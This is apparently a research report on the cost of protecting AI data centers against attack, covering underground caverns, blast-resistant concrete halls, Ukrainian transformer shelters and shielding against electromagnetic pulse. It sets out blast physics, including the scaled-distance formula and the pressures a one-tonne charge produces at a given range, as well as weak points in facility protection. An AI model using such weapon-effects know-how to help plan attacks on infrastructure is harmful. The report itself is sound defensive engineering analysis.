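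Hong Kong's Drainage Services Department says about 64% of the city's land suits large caverns. Yet by 2020 the city had completed only four cavern developments after decades of studies, according to the Legislative Council's *Planning and development of underground space in selected places* (2020). The engineers found that government departments expected caverns to cost more to build and run, and had little experience of working underground. They confirmed that underground facilities generally cost more to run.

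Easier permitting and less noise could be worth more than the land saved by building underground, because local opposition can stop a project altogether. Andersson told DCD that nobody in the area has complained about Lefdal since it opened, and its halls are invisible from outside. But much of a data center's noise comes from chillers and generators, and Lefdal doesn't need cooling towers or large banks of fans because it can use the fjord for cooling. A buried site on a plain would still have loud machinery on the surface. Construction would also be worse for the neighbors, because hauling away the rock for a gigawatt site would take 200,000 to 500,000 truck trips at 25 tonnes a load.

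The most ambitious claims about these benefits come from The Renaissance System, an American company founded in 2026. In October it announced Renaissance, an underground design it wants to license to developers. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company promises up to 1,000 megawatts of computers on 30 acres, protected against drones and electromagnetic pulse, without grid electricity or municipal water. The company hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in early 2027. The performance figures are design targets that nobody has verified in the field.

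Thirty acres is a ninth of the area of the Childress site. The company has rejected fuel cells because they make communities dependent on gas, but Salivio's account includes neither an alternative source for the gigawatt of power nor a way to remove the heat from such a small plot.

The company also claims savings of more than $100 billion over 30 years in the Virginia market, but it is unclear how many sites that covers. A better building could not save that much at a single gigawatt site. On Epoch's numbers, the facility, power and other running costs of an ordinary gigawatt site come to about $2.5 billion a year, or $75 billion over 30 years. To save $100 billion, the company would have to cut chip costs as well or count several campuses. Until it publishes a construction price, its design is not evidence that a new underground hall can cost less than one on the surface.

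## Blast-resistant buildings at or near the surface

Many campuses stand on flat ground with no sound rock below, and an owner who has already started building cannot easily move to a mine. The remaining option is a stronger building, either at ground level or in a shallow pit covered with soil. Enough concrete to resist drones, rockets and near misses by larger missiles would add roughly $2 million to $5 million per megawatt. Such a building costs about as much extra as a new cavern and gives less protection, but it can be built almost anywhere.

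### The light metal hall

The ordinary data hall is a weak starting point for blast resistance. According to an undated article in the trade magazine Mission Critical, earlier owners paid for concrete hardening and smart interiors, but the large cloud companies care about speed and cost and turned data centers into plain industrial sheds. Builders who once used precast concrete panels for the shell switched to metal, at $74 per square foot instead of $123, with roofs that need only withstand a 90-mile-an-hour wind.

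With 6-meter ceilings, the compact and roomy caverns priced earlier have roughly 300 and 800 square meters of floor per megawatt, including electrical plant and corridors. A surface hall with the same contents needs about as much. At that size, switching from precast concrete to metal saved $0.2 million to $0.4 million per megawatt. The article's prices look old, since its figure for a finished site is about $6 million per megawatt, half of Epoch's. Even at double the price, going back to precast would cost less than $1 million per megawatt.

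Ordinary precast panels are stiffer and heavier than sheet metal, but they would not make the hall blast-resistant because a blast can break the connections that hold them to the frame.

### What a blast does to a building

An explosion sends a shock wave through the air. When the wave reaches a wall, the pressure jumps to a peak almost instantly and then fades, usually within a few hundredths of a second. A wall that faces the explosion reflects the wave and bears at least twice the pressure of the incoming wave.

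Blast damage depends on how long the pressure lasts as well as on its peak. A heavy concrete wall moves slowly, so a short blast may end before the wall has bent far. A thin metal panel has little mass, so it moves quickly and tears away from its frame.

Engineers compare explosions by scaled distance,

Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance in meters and W is the weight of the explosive in kilograms of TNT. Explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure. For 1,000 kilograms at 50 meters, the cube root of the weight is 10, so Z is 5. A charge of 125 kilograms has a cube root of 5, and it reaches the same Z at 25 meters. Halving the distance raises the peak as much as multiplying the charge by eight. (The larger charge still does more damage at the same Z, because its push lasts twice as long.)

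A 1,000-kilogram charge going off 50 meters away (Z = 5) produces a peak pressure of roughly 40 kilopascals before any reflection, or about 4 tonnes on each square meter. A 90-mile-an-hour wind exerts about 1 kilopascal. At 100 meters, the peak from the same charge falls to around 15 kilopascals, which would still wreck a light metal building.

Fragments of the weapon's casing and of nearby objects can fly much farther than the damaging part of the blast and go through sheet metal. A close explosion can also knock chunks of concrete off the inner face of a wall, even if nothing pierces the wall. A steel lining catches these chunks. American aircraft shelters usually have steel-lined concrete 460 millimeters thick, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hardened Aircraft Shelters*.

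Distance is cheap protection against a truck bomb. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01* (2003), an earlier edition of its antiterrorism standard, calls it the most cost-effective solution. A FEMA chart in Innovative Engineering's *Practical Application of Physical Security Criteria* (2015) shows the trade-off between spending on stronger walls and on more land and a longer fence. Data centers usually have land to spare. The 270-acre site in Childress, Texas, would be about a kilometer on each side if square, so a guarded fence could keep trucks hundreds of meters from many of its halls.

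A drone or missile flies over the fence, so the building itself has to resist the explosion. A small distance still helps. A screen that sets off a drone three meters from the wall instead of one triples the scaled distance, Z.

### What designers change

The main change is to replace the metal shell with reinforced concrete, which is heavy and contains steel bars that stretch before they snap. The joints matter as much as the thickness of the concrete. Designers run the bars continuously through the corners where walls meet the roof, and tie them closely together so that the joint can bend a long way without breaking, a property engineers call ductility. An attack may leave a ductile wall cracked and bent but the computers behind it intact.

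Every opening has to resist blast as well as the wall around it. Blast doors are heavy steel slabs that close against a strong frame, so the pressure pushes them shut. Air ducts need blast valves, which snap closed when the pressure rises. AI halls have an advantage because they are mostly liquid-cooled and can send most of their heat out through pipes. The cloud halls that Mission Critical describes are often cooled with large volumes of outdoor air, which requires big openings.

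A blast can also jolt the floor hard enough to break server connections or coolant pipes, even if the walls hold. Designers therefore put the cabinets on springs or dampers and fit flexible pipe joints. The cabinets weigh more than a tonne, so they need heavier mounts than those in an office server room.

Soil is the cheapest addition. Banked against the walls, it stops fragments and adds mass. It does the same on the roof, but needs a stronger structure underneath. A 50-megawatt hall holds about $1.3 billion of computers at Epoch's prices, so it is also worth dividing the hall into compartments with thick internal walls to limit how much of that a single weapon can destroy.

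### The American design manuals

The United States publishes two manuals that a designer would probably consult first. One, UFC 3-340-02, covers buildings where people make, test or store explosives. Its main aims are to stop one explosion from setting off another and to protect people and valuable equipment, according to *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*, a page in WBDG, an online library of building guidance. The manual shows how to calculate the load on a wall, how concrete and steel respond, and how to detail the joints. A data center designer could use these methods even though the building contains no explosives.

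UFC 4-010-01, the Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), is instead meant to prevent mass casualties in occupied military buildings. *Updated Military Criteria for Antiterrorism Design* (Gardner and Quiel, 2013) explains that the 2012 edition covers only "Low" and "Very Low" levels of protection, at which designers accept serious damage to the building as long as most people inside survive. A data hall has few people and much fragile equipment, so an owner could meet this standard and still lose every server.

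The Department of Defense's *UFC 3-300-10N* refers designers to a third manual, UFC 3-340-01, for deliberate attack with military weapons. That manual is available only to the government and its contractors, so a commercial builder who wanted to protect a hall against missiles would need help from the government or from a specialist firm with access to it.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

The best recent evidence on what protective concrete costs and how well it works comes from Ukraine. Since 2023, while under repeated attack, the country has built concrete shelters around the large transformers in its high-voltage substations. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system*, an investigation by the news site Business Censor, describes three levels of protection.

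| Level | Construction | Intended protection | Contract cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages full of rock or sand) | Fragments | No unit price published |
| II | Reinforced concrete around each transformer | Direct drone hits, missile fragments | About $2.9 million per transformer at Ukrenergo, $5–12 million at the Restoration Agency |
| III | Large permanent structure | Direct hits by individual missiles | About $109 million per substation |

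The dollar figures assume 41 hryvnias to the dollar. The grid operator Ukrenergo and the state's Restoration Agency built the shelters. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) reports that a parliamentary commission found the Restoration Agency paid three to four times the market price, so Ukrenergo's average of up to 120 million hryvnias (about $2.9 million) is the better guide. That average is consistent with a statement by the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, that a shelter costs less than one $3 million Patriot interceptor, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*.

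The Level II shelters have performed well. Shmyhal said in January 2026 that some had withstood up to 20 drone hits. By October 2025 the commission knew of only one missile that had gone through a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer. A year later, after two months with more than 350 strikes on the energy system, Shmyhal reported one hit on sheltered equipment in the previous six months, according to 24 Канал's *Росія атакувала енергетику понад 350 разів* (2026). By then 235 transformers had shelters. The minister said shelters worked best with a rigid screen that sets off the weapon before it reaches the concrete.

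This record probably makes the concrete look stronger than it is, because Russian forces choose their targets. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament, says they now aim at transformers with only sandbags around them instead of trying to break the concrete shelters. He estimates that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers are in concrete, according to *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах*, a November 2026 article from the outlet Texty. Air defenses also stop some of the weapons. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, credits the combination of passive protection and air defense with repelling some attacks.

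The main dispute is about missiles. Shmyhal says the shelters help even when a ballistic missile hits, cutting repairs from months to a week. Experts interviewed in *Ілюзія захисту* (Дуніна, 2026) disagree, saying that Level II does not save equipment from ballistic missiles. Nobody has published how many missiles have directly hit finished shelters, so we cannot work out how often the shelters survive.

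The shelters also leave most of a substation exposed. According to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026), strikes in November 2026 were damaging equipment again before crews could finish repairs. Ukrenergo has begun to cover control equipment as well as transformers.

Adding concrete to a working site also adds the cost of downtime. Ukrainian News' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed* reports that Ukrenergo has to switch off equipment while crews build around it. An AI data center earns its money by running all the time, so its owner would save a lot by building the protection at the start.

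### What a protected hall might cost

No source gives a price for a blast-resistant AI hall, so the estimate has to come from other strong buildings. LightEdge's Springborn quoted $600 per square foot for a surface data center built to withstand severe tornadoes. American rules require tornado shelters to be designed for winds of up to 250 miles an hour, which exert about 7.5 kilopascals of pressure. Such a building is much stronger than a metal shed, but it may not be designed to withstand a bomb.

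Two large hangars on Guam are another guide to cost. Andersen Air Force Base's *New hangars unveiled at ribbon cutting* gives a price of $128 million for one with 75,000 square feet of floor, or about $1,700 per square foot. Building on Guam is expensive, and the Missile Defense Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction* (2025) uses a local cost index of 2.75. Dividing by that index gives about $620 per square foot on the US mainland. The contracts date from 2014 and 2015, and adding 50% for inflation raises the figure to about $930.

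The Air Force called the second hangar "a hardened facility" in Stars and Stripes' *Air Force base on Guam in midst of $260 million upgrades*, but the hardening appears to be against typhoons. A letter quoted in The War Zone's *Does the U.S. need to be building hardened aircraft shelters* states that Guam has no hardened aircraft shelters. But the second hangar contains over 50,000 cubic yards of concrete, enough to cover its floor more than 5 meters deep. A 20-megawatt data hall with walls and a roof as thick as an aircraft shelter's would need about an eighth as much concrete per square meter, not counting foundations and columns, so the hangar's price is probably a generous allowance for such a hall.

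Real bomber shelters cost more. Walton and Shugart's *Concrete Sky* estimates about $30 million for a shelter to protect a B-21 bomber worth over $600 million, and calls the Pentagon's decision to do without such shelters "foolish". If the shelter has 2,000 square meters of floor, which is a guess, it would cost about $1,400 per square foot. But it also needs a wide roof without columns and a door big enough for a bomber, and a data hall needs neither.

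| Structure | $ per square foot | $ million per MW at 300 m² | $ million per MW at 800 m² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe-tornado building | 600 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Ukrainian Level II shelter, if it covers 400 m² | 670 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Guam hangar, adjusted to the mainland in 2026 | 930 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| B-21 shelter, if it covers 2,000 m² | 1,400 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

These prices cover whole structures, which would replace an ordinary shell and interior costing about $1.1 million per megawatt. Subtracting that cost gives a reasonable range for the premium of $2 million to $5 million per megawatt, or h = 0.17 to 0.42. A spacious hall built at bomber-shelter prices could cost twice as much. Stacking the hall on two or three floors would reduce the area of the roof, which is the part most exposed to attack from the air.

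The Ukrainian row is the least certain. The floor area is a guess because Ukrenergo keeps the details of its shelters secret, and Ukrainian wages are lower than American ones.

Military prices can mislead in the other direction. The Missile Defense Agency's new command center on Guam costs $5,018 per square foot, or about $1,800 after the same adjustment for location. The project description includes protection against earthquakes and cyberattack but no blast hardening, so it would be wrong to use the building's cost to estimate the price of blast-resistant concrete.

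An owner who wants to protect only the computers can spend far less. With current Nvidia cabinets, the computer hall takes up about 60 square meters per megawatt, including a share of the corridors. At $600 to $1,400 per square foot, a vault of that size costs $0.4 million to $0.9 million per megawatt, or around 1.5 to 3.5% of the value of the equipment inside.

### Why the price rises in steps

A wall that is slightly too thin for a weapon may give almost no protection, so owners cannot buy safety in small increments. The first step up from a metal shed is a concrete shell that stops fragments and small drones. Large warheads that explode nearby push on the building harder and for longer, so it needs thicker walls, stronger joints, and doors and valves that can withstand the same blast. A direct hit by a large missile puts an enormous load on one spot, which could be anywhere on the roof.

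Ukraine's contracts give some idea of the size of the last jump. The Restoration Agency signed 22 contracts for Level II structures, worth 19.3 billion hryvnias in total, and 22 for Level III, worth 98.3 billion, or about five times as much. Since the same agency signed both sets, its inflated prices should affect the ratio less than the totals. The same ratio would raise the cost for a data hall from $2–5 million per megawatt to $10–25 million.

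That range may be too high. An extra meter of concrete on a 300-square-meter roof costs about $0.3 million if concrete is $1,000 per cubic meter in place. The stronger walls, columns and foundations cost more, but probably not $8 million. Part of the Ukrainian jump may come from the area covered. UNN's *Almost all Ukrenergo substations have protection against Shahed* describes Level III as a complete cover for the substation, while Business Censor says it was only for the most valuable equipment.

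Ukraine had not finished any Level III structures by October 2025, so nobody knows how well they work. Shmyhal called Level III "still an experiment" in UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun*, and foreign partners would not pay for more until someone had tested it. Work stopped with the structures between 10 and 56% complete. Ukrenergo has since put one substation in an underground concrete bunker and started a second, each costing tens of millions of dollars, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Going underground appears cheaper than the $109 million Level III structure, though the substations may differ in size.

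The last step is protecting against weapons made to penetrate. Their weight is concentrated on a small area of roof, so stopping them takes a roof many times thicker than blast alone would require. The attacker also has an economic advantage, because a heavier weapon needs to get through in only one place, while the owner has to thicken the whole roof. A surface building stops being a sensible choice at this point, and perhaps earlier where good rock is available, because a deep cavern costs $2 million to $5 million per megawatt and its owner can add rock cover for little more.

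Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, and Emirati officials have since been revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack, and blast-resistant concrete is among the likely measures for the project. Officials are also considering halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

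## Shielding against electromagnetic pulse

Shielding a new, compact AI hall from high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would probably cost $1.0 million to $1.4 million per megawatt. That is about a tenth of the ordinary facility cost, and less than the cost of blast-resistant concrete or a new cavern. The estimate covers a closed steel box around the hall and filters on the cables that enter it. It is rough because it relies on a 1980 cost study that leaves out the filters.

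### Three pulses from one explosion

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse with three phases, called E1, E2 and E3. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes them in its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019).

E1, the first phase of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, is over within about a millionth of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons give off a burst of radio energy as they curve through the Earth's magnetic field. The international standard waveform for E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter. Any cable acts as an antenna, and the voltage it picks up can destroy the electronics connected to it. E1 also rises faster than lightning, so a surge protector built for lightning may react too late.

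E2 lasts up to a second and resembles the pulse from a lightning strike. CISA treats it as a smaller risk because equipment that stops E1 usually also stops E2.

E3 lasts for minutes. The fireball first pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and then a patch of hot, electrically conducting air rises across the field. These slow changes drive currents through long conductors, such as transmission lines and undersea cables. CISA recommends that grid operators in the continental United States plan for 85 volts per kilometer, or 8,500 volts along a 100-kilometer line. The current flows through the transformers at each end and can black out the grid. Solar storms have a similar effect, though a nuclear E3 pulse can be much stronger.

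E1 is the main danger to a data center's chips, and E3 is the main danger to its power supply. A shield around the hall can protect the computers from E1, but they will still shut down if the grid fails and the site has no protected generators.

### What the military standard requires

The US military standard for shielding a fixed building is MIL-STD-188-125-1, the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998). It applies to command and communications centers that cannot stop even briefly. The current version is *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021). According to Scott and Rooney's *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (2018), the main recent changes affected the layout of the protection, the test methods and a few pass marks, so the 1998 text is still a fair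 guide to what a builder has to do.

The builder starts with a continuous metal enclosure, normally steel or copper, that covers the walls, ceiling and floor. Equipment inside it needs no special resistance to high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), so the owner of an AI data center can use ordinary commercial servers, both at first and when replacing them a few years later.

Engineers measure the enclosure by its shielding effectiveness in decibels (dB),

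shielding effectiveness = 20 × log₁₀(field outside / field inside)

Every 20 dB of shielding cuts the field tenfold. The required shielding is about 20 dB at 10 kilohertz, rises to 80 dB at 10 megahertz, and stays there up to 1 gigahertz. A shield of 80 dB would cut a field of 50,000 volts per meter to 5.

Thin steel can provide this shielding. IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, calculated that a steel sheet 1.2 millimeters thick absorbs about 80 dB at 10 kilohertz, and one 1.9 millimeters thick about 120 dB. The shield is weakest at the seams between sheets and at the openings for people, power, water and data. Most of the military standard deals with these points of entry.

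Every power wire that enters the shield needs a surge arrester, which diverts a sudden high voltage to ground, and a filter, which blocks fast pulses but lets ordinary current through. Testers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes that rises within 20 billionths of a second, and no more than 10 amperes may reach the inside. The arrester and filter must also survive slower pulses that imitate E2 and E3, the later phases of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. A grid cable must run underground for the last 16 meters before it reaches the shield.

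The standard sets a goal of no more than two grid connections through the shield. A 100-megawatt hall could meet it by bringing power in at high voltage. At 34,500 volts, the hall needs about 1,700 amperes on each of three wires, but at 480 volts, a common voltage inside American buildings, it needs about 120,000. With high-voltage connections, the transformers would have to stand inside the steel box, which would need to be bigger to hold them.

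Ordinary data cables have to switch to optical fiber before they reach the shield. Glass carries no current, so the fiber needs only a narrow metal tube to pass through the wall. Data centers already use fiber for their outside connections, so this is one of the easier requirements.

**Pipes and air ducts.** Radio waves cannot travel far down a metal tube that is too narrow for their wavelength. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. The standard sets a cutoff frequency of at least 1.5 gigahertz, and for an empty round pipe the largest diameter that meets it is

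d = 0.586 × (speed of light) / (cutoff frequency) = 0.586 × 3×10⁸ / 1.5×10⁹ ≈ 0.12 meters

The pipe must also be long enough to give 80 dB at 1 gigahertz, which takes about 40 centimeters.

A 12-centimeter pipe is narrow for cooling a large AI hall. To carry away 100 megawatts of heat while warming by 10°C, water has to flow at about 2.4 cubic meters a second. At a typical speed of 2.5 meters a second, that would take about 90 pipes in each direction, and possibly more, because water inside a pipe lowers its cutoff frequency. The standard's goal is fewer than 20 pipes in total. Builders can use fewer, larger pipes by fitting a bundle of narrow metal tubes inside each one, like the metal honeycomb that covers an air duct, but the pumps then have to work somewhat harder.

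**Doors.** People enter through a small shielded lobby with two metal doors, or through a metal corridor with a door at each end. Interlocks keep at least one door shut except during an emergency evacuation. The corridor also works as a waveguide, so it must be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its opening. A corridor 1 meter wide and 2.2 meters high would need to be about 12 meters long. Large equipment can come in through a separate opening with a shielded cover.

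Inspectors check the shield's seams during construction, as welders finish them. Once the shield is complete, testers measure how much of a radio signal gets through it and inject current into each cable. They test again with the computers installed and running. These tests are essential because a bad seam looks like a good one and doesn't affect the data center's normal operation.

The owner has to repeat the tests at least every seven years, and retest part of the shield after cutting a new hole. AI operators may replace their chips more often than that, and newer cabinets may need more power and water. An owner could avoid some of the cutting by installing spare, capped pipes and cable entries at the start.

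Computers give off weak radio emissions that a spy can pick up from outside. Both the Department of Defense and CISA note that the metal barrier used to block a pulse also helps prevent this. An AI company worried about theft might value that protection even if it never expected a nuclear attack.

### How much protection a data center needs

The military standard may be more than a data center needs. CISA defines four levels of protection based on how long an organization can tolerate an outage.

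| Level | Longest acceptable outage | Main measures | Backup power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Days | Unplug spare equipment; fit lightning-rated surge protectors | One week |
| 2 | Hours | EMP-rated surge protectors, fiber links, better uninterruptible power supplies | One week, protected against EMP |
| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 dB; civilian international standards | 30 days, protected against EMP |
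| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding; military standards, double-door entrances and military test methods | 30 days or more, to military standard |

CISA's examples for Level 4 include nuclear command and control, medical life support and air traffic control. An AI service, by contrast, rarely has to come back within seconds, and a training run can restart from its last saved state. A Department of Homeland Security report quoted in Defense One (2022) allows lighter protection where outages and speed are not critical, with staff who restart the system or repair it from spare parts.

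Relying on spare parts is a weak plan for an AI data center, however. The baseline site holds $26 million of computers per megawatt, and nobody keeps a second set. After a pulse that damaged electronics across a continent, replacements might take years. The owner could therefore accept an interruption but not the loss of the chips, which suggests Level 3.

CISA's modeling somewhat supports this choice. For equipment on a 100-foot Ethernet cable, CISA predicted widespread damage without shielding, localized damage with 20 dB of shielding, and none with 30 dB. But AI servers may be more sensitive than the modeled equipment. A 30 dB shield would still let through about 1,600 of the original 50,000 volts per meter, which might crash some machines.

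Choosing 30 dB may also save less than it seems. IIT Research Institute planned to price welded shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB but ended up with a single design, because steel thinner than 3 millimeters buckles when crews weld it on site, and 3-millimeter steel is already good enough for 100 dB. The savings at Level 3 would have to come from cheaper joints, less demanding filters and simpler tests.

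### The 1980 cost study

The study priced a shield for a one-story concrete communications center, 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high, using Chicago wages and prices from December 1979. Without a shield, the building would have cost about $475,000, or $39.50 per square foot, including wiring, plumbing and air conditioning.

| Design | Shield | Shield plus 20 years of testing and upkeep |
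| --- | --- | --- |
| New building, welded shield on the outside | $875,000 | $1,061,000 |
| New building, welded shield on the inside | $910,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Existing building, inner walls removed and replaced | $1,455,000 | $1,641,000 |
| Existing building, inner walls kept | $1,750,000 | $1,936,000 |
| New building, pinned sheets instead of welding | $340,000 | $526,000 |

A welded shield cost nearly twice as much as the building it protected. Most of the money went on labor. For the inside shield, ironworkers accounted for 74% of the cost before overheads and profit, and the shielding material for 21%. The ironworkers needed almost an hour for every square foot of steel.

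Shielding an existing building cost 60 to 92% more than shielding a new one. In the cheaper retrofit, the steel and ironworkers cost slightly less than in the new building, $634,000 compared with $685,000. The extra money went to stripping out the interior and installing new partitions, wiring, pipes and ducts. In the more expensive retrofit, crews also had to cover both faces of every inner wall.

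The pinned design avoids nearly all the welding. Workers overlap thin galvanized sheets by four inches, fire a steel pin through them every three inches, and spray the seams with molten zinc so current can cross them. The building would have needed about 85,000 pins. IIT Research Institute called the price a rough estimate and warned that nobody had tested a whole building of this kind. It was especially unsure about the floor, where heavy equipment might crack the zinc, and estimated that a welded floor would add $100,000. AI cabinets are heavy, so a data center would probably need the welded floor.

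US Army researchers later pursued a similar idea in *Effectiveness of Low-Cost Electromagnetic Shielding Using Nail-Together Galvanized Steel* (Williams, Kennedy and McCormack, 1992), which tested a structure made of very thin sheets and ordinary galvanized nails. Shields with bolted or riveted seams have a history of high repair bills, so the initial saving may not last. They make most sense for a building that has a short life or needs only 30 dB of shielding.

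Testing and upkeep came to $186,000 over 20 years. Doors accounted for about three fifths of this, because their moving parts and metal contacts wear out and need weekly inspection, monthly cleaning and eventually replacement. The total excludes repairs to bad seams. It also excludes a full-scale test with a simulated pulse, which would have cost about $500,000 in 1975, more than the cost of the building without shielding.

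The study's largest omission is electrical protection. It prices the steel room where cables enter but not the filters, arresters and circuit breakers inside. It also excludes architects' and engineers' fees.

### From a small building to an AI hall

A shield encloses the building, so its cost scales with the building's surface area. The 1980 building's floor and roof are 12,000 square feet each and its walls total 10,400, which makes 34,400 square feet. The inside shield cost $910,000, or about $26 per square foot.

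American consumer prices have risen a little more than fourfold since 1979, and construction costs have risen somewhat faster. Multiplying the 1979 cost by five gives $130 per square foot today.

A hall 500 feet wide, 600 feet long and 30 feet high has 300,000 square feet of floor. At 100 megawatts, that is 280 square meters per megawatt, close to the 300 estimated earlier for a compact design with its electrical plant indoors. The shield needs

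2 × 300,000 + 2 × (500 + 600) × 30 = 666,000 square feet

of steel. At $130 per square foot, it costs $87 million, or $0.9 million per megawatt. The next table compares this with a roomier hall and with a shield around the computers alone, all 30 feet high.

| What the shield encloses | Floor per MW | Steel for 100 MW | Shield cost per MW | Share of F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers only | 60 m² | 160,000 sq ft | $0.2 million | 2% |
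| Compact hall with electrical plant | 280 m² | 666,000 sq ft | $0.9 million | 7% |
| Roomy hall with electrical plant | 800 m² | 1,840,000 sq ft | $2.4 million | 20% |

A fivefold price rise is a guess, and a factor of four would lower the middle figure to $0.7 million. A large, plain hall should also be easier to weld than a small building with seven columns and several internal rooms, and machines could do some of the work. But few welders have experience with this kind of shield. At the 1980 rate, the compact hall would take ironworkers about 635,000 hours, a year's work for more than 300 people, so the shield could also delay the opening.

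These figures exclude filters and arresters. Their cost depends on the power entering the hall rather than the hall's size, so packing the computers closer together does not reduce it. A plausible allowance for the filters, judging by Bank of America's prices for other electrical and cooling items, is $0.1 million to $0.5 million per megawatt. This brings the total for a compact hall to $1.0 million to $1.4 million per megawatt, a hardening premium h of 0.08 to 0.11, or about 3 to 4% of the baseline all-in cost. Protecting generators and outdoor cooling equipment would cost extra.

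Upkeep is a minor expense. Scaling the 1980 figure by area and price gives about $9,000 per megawatt a year, which is probably too high because a hall with 19 times as much steel would need fewer than 19 times as many doors. Lost computing time could cost more. The baseline site costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, or $23,000 per megawatt a day, so a one-day shutdown for testing would cost more than two years of upkeep.

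### Why the percentages disagree

Specialists usually quote the cost of EMP protection as a percentage. A cost note from BEST EMP Solutions, apparently a vendor, cites estimates from two conference talks. In 2015, William Radasky put the cost at 3 to 4% for a new facility and 10 to 20% for an existing one. In 2020, B. Piemonte put it at 5 to 10% for a new facility and more than 30% for an existing one. The estimates cover E1 and radio-frequency weapons but not E3.

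CISA gives 1 to 5% for new systems at Level 4, and far less than 1% for many sites at Level 3. These figures don't independently confirm Radasky's, because he is one of the guidelines' two principal authors. He also founded Metatech, which specializes in electromagnetic protection, and people who sell or design shields have a reason to make them sound affordable. Neither the note nor the guidelines' summary shows how the percentages were derived.

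Shielding adds little to the cost of an AI hall, whereas the 1980 shield cost nearly twice as much as its building, mostly because the hall costs far more per square foot. With the same fivefold increase, the 1980 building would cost about $200 per square foot today. An AI hall at $12 million per megawatt, with 100 megawatts on 300,000 square feet, costs $4,000 per square foot, or 20 times as much, because it is full of transformers, switchgear and pumps. The larger hall also needs less steel per square foot of floor, 2.2 square feet instead of 2.9.

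The dollar amounts also depend on which costs the percentages apply to. Radasky's 3 to 4% comes to $0.4 million to $0.5 million per megawatt if it refers to the facility alone, and $1.1 million to $1.5 million if it includes the computers. Piemonte's 5 to 10% of the facility cost comes to $0.6 million to $1.2 million. CISA's percentage for Level 4 applies to the whole system, which costs $38 million per megawatt, and gives $0.4 million to $1.9 million. The estimate of $1.0 million to $1.4 million falls within CISA's range and overlaps with Piemonte's. Only Radasky's figure, applied to the facility alone, looks too low for a full military shield around the whole hall, though it could be enough for one around just the computers.

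### Ways to use less steel

Dense cabinets make it much cheaper to shield the computers. With cabinets of 10 kilowatts each, a shield around the computer hall alone would cost about $2.7 million per megawatt. With current Nvidia cabinets, at 142 kilowatts each, the cost would fall to $0.2 million per megawatt. As with a cavern, the saving is smaller if the shield also encloses the electrical plant.

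A shield inside a rock cavern needs more steel per square meter of floor because caverns are usually long and narrow. A hall 15 meters wide and 6 meters high has 2.8 square meters of surface for each square meter of floor, about a quarter more than the compact hall above ground.

Operators could instead shield each cabinet separately, and CISA includes shielded racks among its Level 3 measures. If a cabinet is about 0.6 meters wide, 1.2 deep and 2.2 high, the cabinets for each megawatt have less than half the surface area of the hall around them. But a 100-megawatt site has about 700 cabinets, and each would need its own filters, shielded pipe connections and tight-fitting door, which makes far more openings to maintain than a single large shield has. Each cabinet would also lose its protection whenever a technician opened it.

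Other materials might reduce the welding. WBDG lists metal foil and conductive paint for whole buildings and describes electrically conductive concrete as an emerging option. The concrete would be especially useful in a blast-resistant hall, where the owner is already paying for thick walls and a roof. It would still need reliable joints and the same treatment at every opening.

### Adding a shield later

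An owner who delays shielding an AI hall because the threat is uncertain could face a far more expensive retrofit than the one in the 1980 building. The extra cost in that study came from removing and replacing the interior. A modern data hall has far more electrical and cooling equipment to move, and the floor shield has to go underneath much of it. The hall would also stand idle during the work, which would cost about $0.7 million per megawatt per month.

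That makes the higher retrofit estimates, of 30% or more, believable for data centers. It may also help explain why Interference Technology's *Resiliency of Critical Infrastructure* describes military standards as sometimes very costly and impractical for private infrastructure, most of which is already built.

As a compromise, builders could weld only the floor during construction. The floor makes up 45% of the steel in the compact hall and would cost about $0.4 million per megawatt. Crews could add the walls and ceiling later without lifting the cabinets, although welding a steel ceiling above working computers would be slow and risky.

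## Protecting the power supply and the cooling

A protected hall stops working within minutes if it loses power or cooling, and the equipment for both is hard to enclose at gigawatt scale. Sheltering the outdoor coolers and the substation would add roughly $1 million to $2 million per megawatt. A protected gas power plant would add another $3 million to $5.5 million per megawatt, which could make it the most expensive part of the project.

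The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026 caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery, and led to water damage from putting out fires, Amazon reported, according to Fortune (2026). At the Bahrain site, the drone landed near the building rather than on it.

Batteries can keep computers running through a short power cut, but they don't remove the heat the computers produce. An Nvidia cabinet that draws 142 kilowatts weighs about 1.4 tonnes, most of it metal. If the coolant stopped and the chips kept running, the cabinet would warm by about 12°C a minute.

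### Where a gigawatt of heat can go

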